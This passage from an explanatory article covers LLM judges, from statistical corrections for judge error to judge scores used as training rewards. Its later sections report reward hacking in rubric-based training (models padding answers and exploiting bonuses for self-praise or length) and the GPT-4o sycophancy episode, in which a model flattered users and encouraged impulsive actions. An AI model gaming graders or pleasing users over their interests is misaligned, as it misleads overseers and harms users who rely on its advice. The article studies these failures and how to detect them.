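The uncorrected score has the smallest margin of error, but its interval is the only one that contains none of the other estimates. Having the judge grade ten times as many answers hardly makes the corrected scores more precise, because most of their uncertainty comes from the human labels. With this judge, the Rogan-Gladen correction is even less precise than ignoring the judge and averaging the 200 human labels.

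That happens with real judges too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculate that a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right at least 85% of the time before their correction can beat the same number of human labels. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval. They also applied the correction to six models' win rates in Chatbot Arena, using a tenth of the human votes as labels. The 95% intervals contained the human win rate at least 95% of the time, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

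A newer version of prediction-powered inference gives the judge less weight when it is less accurate. The estimate is

$$\text{human average} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's average on new answers} - \text{judge's average on labelled answers})$$

and a program chooses $\lambda$ to make the variance as small as possible. At 1 this is the original method, and at 0 it uses only the human labels, so a useless judge does little harm.

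With the Rogan-Gladen correction, a tester can also gain precision by choosing which answers to label. In the example, specificity contributes more uncertainty than sensitivity, so under Lee, Zeng and colleagues' rule the tester would label about five bad answers for every three good ones. The tester doesn't know which answers are bad before someone labels them, but may be able to find more bad ones in an older set.

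### One correction for two models

If the Rogan-Gladen correction is often less precise than human labels alone, its main advantage is that a team can measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity once and apply them to every new model without paying for more labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the reused correction can be badly wrong when the judge grades one model more accurately than another.

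Suppose models A and B are both truly 50% correct, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both. Its specificity is 0.8 on A but only 0.7 on B, perhaps because B's wrong answers sound more plausible. The judge accepts

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 55\%$$

of A's answers and

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 60\%$$

of B's. The team uses the average specificity, 0.75, for both models:

$$\theta_A = \frac{0.55 + 0.75 - 1}{0.65} \approx 46\% \qquad \theta_B = \frac{0.60 + 0.75 - 1}{0.65} \approx 54\%$$

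The correction widens a false difference of five points to nearly eight. Grading more answers would only make the team more confident in that false difference. If the team uses the grader's specificity for each model separately, the formula gives 50% for both.

Fiedler found this failure in real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with an answer key. Mistral Large then judged whether their reasoning led to the right answer, with the final letter removed. On biology questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

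| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, newer version | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction ranked the wrong model higher, with high confidence. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so applying Qwen's rates to both made Gemma look far worse than it was. Using separate rates removed the false confidence but gave an interval too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference identified the better model but overstated its lead, and its interval excluded the true value. Some of the judge's rejections may have been reasonable, though, because a model can pick the right letter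 for bad reasons and the answer key records only the letter.

On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equal, with Gemma 0.3 points ahead. The sum of the judge's sensitivity and specificity didn't differ clearly between the models, so using the same correction for both looked safe. But the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0. The newer version of prediction-powered inference put Gemma 0.9 points behind, with an interval that included the true difference.

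Fiedler recommends labelling some answers from every model in the comparison and reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each. This requires much of the labelling that reuse was meant to avoid. Reuse may still be worthwhile for a team that has found the judge's error rates stable across several models, as long as the next model isn't too different from those.

### Five labelled datasets

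Jain and colleagues also corrected the judges' verdicts on programming feedback. They applied the equation behind the Rogan-Gladen correction to each pair of a judge and a model that wrote feedback. With 14 judges and 14 models, there are 196 equations. They have 42 unknowns, which are each model's share of valid feedback and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. A program searches for the values that best fit the verdicts while staying close to the known results for the models with human labels.

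Without human labels, the estimates were off by as much as 15.8 percentage points, which was worse than the minority veto. There were far more equations than unknowns, but different combinations of lenient judges and bad feedback could still explain the same verdicts. Labels for one model's feedback made the method about as accurate as the veto, and labels for five models reduced the error to 1.2 points.

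Jain and colleagues describe this as twice as good as the veto, but the comparison is probably too favourable. Only six models had human labels, so calibrating on five left one to test on. The 1.2-point error is an average over six such tests, while the veto's 2.8 points appears to be its largest error on any of the six models.

The models were also very similar, with four of the six having between 92.8% and 93.5% valid feedback. Ignoring the judges and guessing the average of the other five models each time would have given an average error of 2.3 points. The correction did better than that, but a test on models of more varied quality would be more convincing. Labelling also took a lot of human work, about 200 hours for five of the six datasets.

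### If the human graders disagree

All these corrections estimate the score human graders would have given, including any mistakes they would have made. Lee, Zeng and colleagues assume that the humans agree or that the tester has a rule for settling disagreements. If more than one score is defensible, the choice of rule can matter more than the judge's errors.

Suppose all the human graders accept 80 of the 200 labelled answers, all of them reject another 80, and they split evenly on the remaining 40. The judge accepts 122 of the 200, as before, and 60% of the new answers. Prediction-powered inference then gives these results:

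| How the tester treats the split answers | Human average | Judge's excess | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good | 60% | 1 point | 59% |
| As bad | 40% | 21 points | 39% |
| As the share of graders who accept them | 50% | 11 points | 49% |

More labels would narrow the interval around each corrected score, but the three scores would stay 10 points apart. The last row uses soft labels, so its result is the average share of graders who would accept an answer, not the share of answers that are good.

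Rao and Callison-Burch ran into this problem with a set of essays by English learners. Nearly half of the average human scores fell exactly halfway between two levels. When the researchers rounded these up, the Decider's scores were on average 0.46 levels below the human scores. The gap was 0.23 levels with unrounded averages and disappeared when the halfway scores were rounded down. A statistical correction based on the rounded-up scores would have raised the Decider's scores by nearly half a level, while one based on the rounded-down scores would have left them unchanged.

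Some comparisons hold under any rule for counting split answers. If another system scores 70% with every split answer counted as bad, it is ahead of the system in the table even if that system gets credit for all of its own. If it scores 50% that way, the ranking depends on the rule, and the tester has to say which one was used.

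## When the grader's score is the training reward

A tester can correct an evaluation score because the answers stay the same while people check them. In training, the scores change what the model writes next. If a judge scores one kind of answer too highly, the model produces more of that kind, and human labels collected at the start of training soon describe answers the model no longer gives.

### From scores to a changed model

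OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. In outline, the loop works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to a prompt.
2. One or more graders score each answer.
3. A program adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
4. The process repeats with other prompts.

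Suppose a model writes eight replies to the parent of the feverish child, and the judge gives higher scores to the three that name warning signs. After the update, the model is slightly more likely to name warning signs when replying to this parent and to others with similar questions.

Most of the experiments below use *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, which compares each answer with the others in its group. For an answer with score $r_i$, it calculates the *advantage*

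$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the effect is larger the further the advantage is from zero. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* that every word of an answer gets the same advantage. If a reply describes the warning signs very well but gives the wrong dose, training therefore makes both parts more likely or both less likely.

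Dividing by the standard deviation can make noise look like a real difference. Suppose four replies are equally good, but a noisy judge scores them 0.70, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.70. The mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.035.

| Group | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good replies, noisy judge | 0.70, 0.75, 0.65, 0.70 | 0, 1.41, −1.41, 0 |
| Replies that really differ | 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.0 | −1.26, −0.63, 0.63, 1.26 |

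The best and worst scores are 0.1 apart in the first group and 0.8 apart in the second, yet the largest advantages are about the same size.

Averaging several judge runs doesn't solve this for equally good replies, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the noise and the advantages stay about as large. Averaging does help when replies differ in quality, because the noise becomes small relative to the real differences. Another option is to not divide by the standard deviation, as in a variant called Dr. GRPO. The largest advantage would then be 0.05 in the first group and 0.4 in the second.

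If all the scores in a group are the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that at one point in a training run, all eight answers got full marks on the rubric in 41.2% of groups.

### Where the reward can come from

One source of the reward is a reward model that developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. It runs quickly, but *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that such models need large numbers of comparisons and tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting. Reward models also return only a number, so a developer can't see why one reply to the parent scored higher than another.

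Grading with a rubric shows the reasons for a score, criterion by criterion. Chen and colleagues say that rubrics were mainly an evaluation tool until 2023, and that researchers later began using them as training signals. Training with rubrics is difficult because somebody has to write criteria for thousands of prompts.

A judge can instead write its own critique of an answer before scoring the answer. This needs no rubric for each prompt, and the judge may notice a fault that nobody thought to list. But the judge may apply a different standard to each answer. If the same model writes both the answers and the critiques, it will probably miss many of its own mistakes.

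The easiest reward to compute is agreement among the model's own answers. If five of eight answers to a maths question say 42 and three say 41, a program can reward the five. This requires no judge, but if 41 is correct, training makes the mistake more common. The method also needs answers that a program can match, so it rarely works for long answers such as two pages of advice to a parent.

Developers can combine these sources, as OpenAI says it does. The remaining evidence here is mostly about rubrics and user ratings, for which researchers and OpenAI have published detailed results.

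### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small openly available model, on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. OpenAI models used a reference answer to write a rubric for each question, with 7.5 criteria on average. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, judged 16 answers to each question during training.

In one version, the judge checked each criterion separately and a program calculated the weighted share of the criteria that the answer met. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those about avoiding a common mistake 0.9. In the other version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10, which a program converted to a reward between 0 and 1. The second version did better overall.

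The researchers compared these methods with simpler rewards, including a score from 1 to 10 given without a rubric or reference answer. The rubric reward improved results over that score by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Both are relative gains, so a rise from 30% to 33% would count as 10%.

A further experiment used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing:

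| What the judge used to score answers in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Neither rubric nor reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, produced without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, produced from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric written without a reference answer was only 0.3 points better than a reference answer without a rubric, although Gunjal and colleagues call even their weakest rubric method significantly better. Using the reference answer to write the rubric produced the clearer gain, so the method depends more on answer keys than it first appears to.

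GPT-4o mini also graded the HealthBench results, so a model that had learned to produce answers that this grader scores highly would do well in both training and testing. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but more trustworthy because that test has an answer key.

### Sturdier checks and expert rubrics

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to leave less of the grading to a judge. Their model answered questions about images. If a criterion concerned a checkable value, such as the time on a clock, an AI model extracted the value from the answer and a program compared it with the correct one. The extracting model couldn't see the correct value, so it couldn't copy that value. A judge handled the remaining criteria. An answer that clearly failed an essential criterion got no reward.

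This raised the average score over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data, compared with training that checked only the final answer. The researchers used those same benchmarks to pick each method's best checkpoint (a saved version of the model), so both methods' scores may be a little high.

Their test of the graders is more informative. It compared the full system with one that left all the checking to an AI model, on both ordinary answers and answers made to fool a grader.

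| | With program checks | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary answers | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Undeserved credit when the final answer was missing | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Undeserved credit for adversarial answers | 18.0% | 21.2% |

Someone who looked only at accuracy on ordinary answers would have chosen the grader that was easier to exploit. The differences are modest, but they can matter because training repeatedly rewards whatever gets undeserved credit.

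Bansal and colleagues, who work at the investment company Vanguard, looked for a way to use scarce expert time. Their model rewrote search queries so that a search system would find better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their reasons, which the researchers turned into a four-part rubric. They checked the judge's rubric scores against expert grades they had held back, then used the reward

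$$R = a R_{\text{search}} + (1-a) R_{\text{expert}}$$

where $R_{\text{search}}$ measures the search results, $R_{\text{expert}}$ is the judge's rubric score and $a$ sets the balance between them.

Part of the aim was to avoid groups with identical scores. If a reward is simply pass or fail and each of $G$ answers passes independently with probability $p$, all of them get the same score with probability

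$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

If eight answers each have an independent 10% chance of passing, there is a 43% chance that all of them fail. In the experiment, scores differed within 6.5% of groups of answers under the pass-or-fail reward and 44% under the combined reward. The combined reward also improved two measures of search quality by up to 6% and 6.7%.

The spread alone doesn't prove the reward was more informative, because a noisy judge would also give different scores to equally good answers. The search improvement is better evidence, but it doesn't show what the experts' rubric could achieve alone. $R_{\text{search}}$ depended on whether a document contained a known correct answer, and the test used general questions instead of financial ones.

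### Why noise slows learning and bias grows

A judge can make many mistakes and still train a model in the right direction. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the important quantity is

$$J = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{good}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{bad})$$

If a judge accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, $J$ is the difference, 0.6. Good answers still receive a higher average reward, so training makes them more common, but more slowly than it would with a perfect judge. If $J$ is zero, the verdicts don't help distinguish good answers from bad ones. If it is negative, bad answers receive the higher average reward, and training favours them.

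This argument requires the judge's mistakes to be random among answers of the same quality. In the earlier example, the judge happened to give the second reply 0.75, but next time it may favour the first or the third. Nothing in the text predicts these mistakes, so the model can't learn a feature from them, and they mostly cancel out over thousands of prompts.

Now suppose the four replies are still equally good, but two are long and the judge adds 0.05 for length. The scores are 0.75, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.70, and the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The same thing happens on every prompt like this, so a bonus too small to matter much on a leaderboard repeatedly pushes the model towards longer replies.

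*Reward hacking* means that training increases the reward by exploiting the grader's errors instead of improving the answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding known biases to a judge. They count a case as reward hacking when the bias in the judge's scores keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

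Researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on two tasks and added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. In six of eight combinations of task and feature, the model learned to exploit the bonus while its score without the bonus levelled off or fell. This began between training steps 68 and 478, usually earlier when the feature already tended to appear in good answers.

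The damage also showed in separate tests. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after ordinary training, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. The bonus was large and deliberate, so the experiment shows that this damage can happen but doesn't measure how often ordinary judges cause it.

### Experiments with noisy rewards

Researchers usually study noise on maths or programming tasks, where they know the correct verdict and can change some verdicts on purpose. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) did this with 10,239 Python problems and values of $J$ from −0.1 to 1, training five times at each setting. It predicts that noise mainly affects how fast the model learns as long as $J$ is positive, and *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports results consistent with that. A developer with a fixed budget may still end up with a worse model if learning is slower.

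If the error rates are known, a program can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) made the grader accept 10% of wrong answers and reject 20% of right ones. One of its two corrections changes each reward $r$ to

$$\frac{r - 0.1}{1 - 0.1 - 0.2}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction applied to a single verdict. An acceptance becomes 1.29 and a rejection becomes −0.14, so the average reward is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. Both corrections beat uncorrected training and came close to training with correct rewards. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) extends the idea to existing reward models and estimates the error rates from separate data.

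*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes how much noise training can tolerate. An earlier study had found large gains on maths tests even when the answer key was supposedly all wrong, but some of the answers in that key were correct. When the key was truly wrong, more elaborate training methods did no better than ordinary GRPO.

The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because a wrong answer key introduces a consistent bias on the affected question rather than random errors. If the key lists 41 when the correct answer is 42, the model earns a reward for answering 41 every time that question comes up.

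A judge's mistakes can also follow a pattern. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* notes that they depend on factors such as answer order and instruction wording, so they are neither uniform nor independent. A correction based on error rates from the start of training may stop working once the model learns which wrong answers the judge accepts. The experiments give good reason to tolerate some random errors from a judge, but little reason to tolerate predictable ones.

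### Higher scores and worse answers

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies graded the answers separately, and their scores were never part of the reward.

With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Among criteria for which the answer had newly gained credit, the share that all three panel members rejected, weighted by points, rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, this share stayed between 15% and 28% across the two subjects, with no upward trend. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed much the same pattern as the smaller model when trained on medicine with the weak judge.

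The judges gave undeserved credit in three ways, each about equally often. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, assumed something the answer hadn't stated, or mistook a related topic for the required point. The proportions were similar for both judges, but the weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes.

A stronger judge did not make up for a poor rubric. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it graded with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it graded without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

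The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, and only 9% was for correctness or things to avoid. A model could therefore earn points by adding another warning or list of symptoms, and few criteria penalised irrelevant or false additions. The evidence is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once in each setting, but another group found a similar problem.

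*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) used two sets of HealthBench criteria to test a model before and after medical training. On the detailed criteria written for each conversation, the model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On broader criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer clearly says when to seek urgent care, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. An AI model, rather than physicians, graded the answers on both sets.

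One test prompt was "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

The researchers also edited answers from the untrained model to see how each change affected the reward. Naming something specific without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the score by about one point, so the effect of deleting the key advice was hardly distinguishable from that of rewording.

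The effect of rubric training varied by subject. Two judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model in medicine, but both preferred the trained one in dialogue and almost always in writing. They disagreed about science. The evidence that training made answers worse is strongest for medical advice from fairly small models, and it isn't enough to assume the same loss in every subject.

### When users supplied the ratings

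On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It soon found that the updated model was more *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers put pleasing users ahead of giving good advice. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down often means something went wrong, but users can also prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also changed other things, including how the model used memory, and called its explanation an early assessment, so the case doesn't show how much of the damage the ratings alone caused.

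OpenAI's ordinary tests and its trials with a small number of users looked good. But the trials also measured signs of what users preferred, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they were poorly suited to detecting a model that people liked for bad reasons.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and it decided to trust the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

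### Changing the rubric during training

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest updating rubrics as new faults appear. If replies to the parent grow too long, for example, someone can add a criterion that rewards putting clear advice near the top. This addresses the omission, but updating the rubric takes work, and the model may learn to exploit a different weakness in the new version.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a change that needs fewer resources. At each training step, a program ignored a random 30% or 50% of the criteria, the same ones for every answer in a group. An easy way to satisfy one criterion then earned a reward only some of the time.

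They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. A stronger judge graded the models every 20 steps, and its scores were never used in the reward. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the largest model.

| Training | Medicine, best score | Medicine, late average | Science, best score | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Half the criteria ignored | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

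Ignoring criteria reduced the late decline but did not stop it. Stopping ordinary training near its best point would have given a better science model than training to the end with half the criteria. Selecting criteria at random also can't add one that the rubric lacks.

### Graders that stay out of the reward

To know when to stop training, a developer needs a grader whose scores don't enter the reward. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the stronger judge's score peaked around step 240, but the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, so it was too expensive to grade every answer but affordable for occasional checks.

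A separate grader can make the same mistakes as the training judge, as panels often do. It should also grade some answers without the rubric, because Mahmoud and colleagues' panel approved of the trained model only when it used the rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that doesn't require a second grader. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and a program measures how likely the same model would be to write them without it. As the model learns the rubric's criteria during training, the probabilities with and without the rubric move closer together. This measure tracked the panel's rubric scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 in each run, and peaked at about the same time. It can help a developer decide when to stop training, but it probably won't reveal faults the rubric doesn't cover.

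### Penalties and stricter scoring

Penalizing length would shorten an 11,000-character reply, but the shorter answer could still omit the decision that matters. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, cutting answers by 42% did not change their score on the physicians' criteria.

Developers can also penalise a model for moving too far from its starting version. In the same study, this penalty restored good answers only when it was strong enough to stop the model learning. A weaker penalty may still prevent odd or broken text, which is one reason Bansal and colleagues used one.

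Combining the criteria differently worked better. When the researchers grouped the existing criteria and gave points only if an answer met every criterion in a group, the model recovered a third of its loss on the physicians' criteria. Extra advice could no longer make up for a missing essential in the same group. Their full method also cancelled a group's points for serious faults, such as delaying urgent care. It kept the gain on the detailed criteria and raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

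*OPD Before RL* addresses answers that get credit just for claiming to be correct. Its revised instructions require the judge to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marks as met. Scores fell when the judge regraded answers this way, which suggests that some of the earlier credit was undeserved.

### Human audits

People can notice faults that the rubric and the other graders miss, but only if they read the model's answers as it changes during training. Bansal and colleagues checked their rubric against expert grades before training. That can catch a bad rubric early, but it can't show how well the rubric will work on answers the model learns to write later.

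An audit doesn't have to cover every answer. A developer could give doctors a random sample of answers from several points in training, plus some answers on which the training judge and a separate grader disagree. The random sample is important because both graders can make the same mistake, and reviewing only their disagreements would miss it. The doctors should first read each answer without the rubric and say whether they would want a patient to receive it.

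The auditors also need the authority to delay a release. OpenAI's testers noticed something wrong with GPT-4o, but the company gave more weight to favourable ratings. It has since said it will block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the evidence comes from testers' impressions and the user trials look good.
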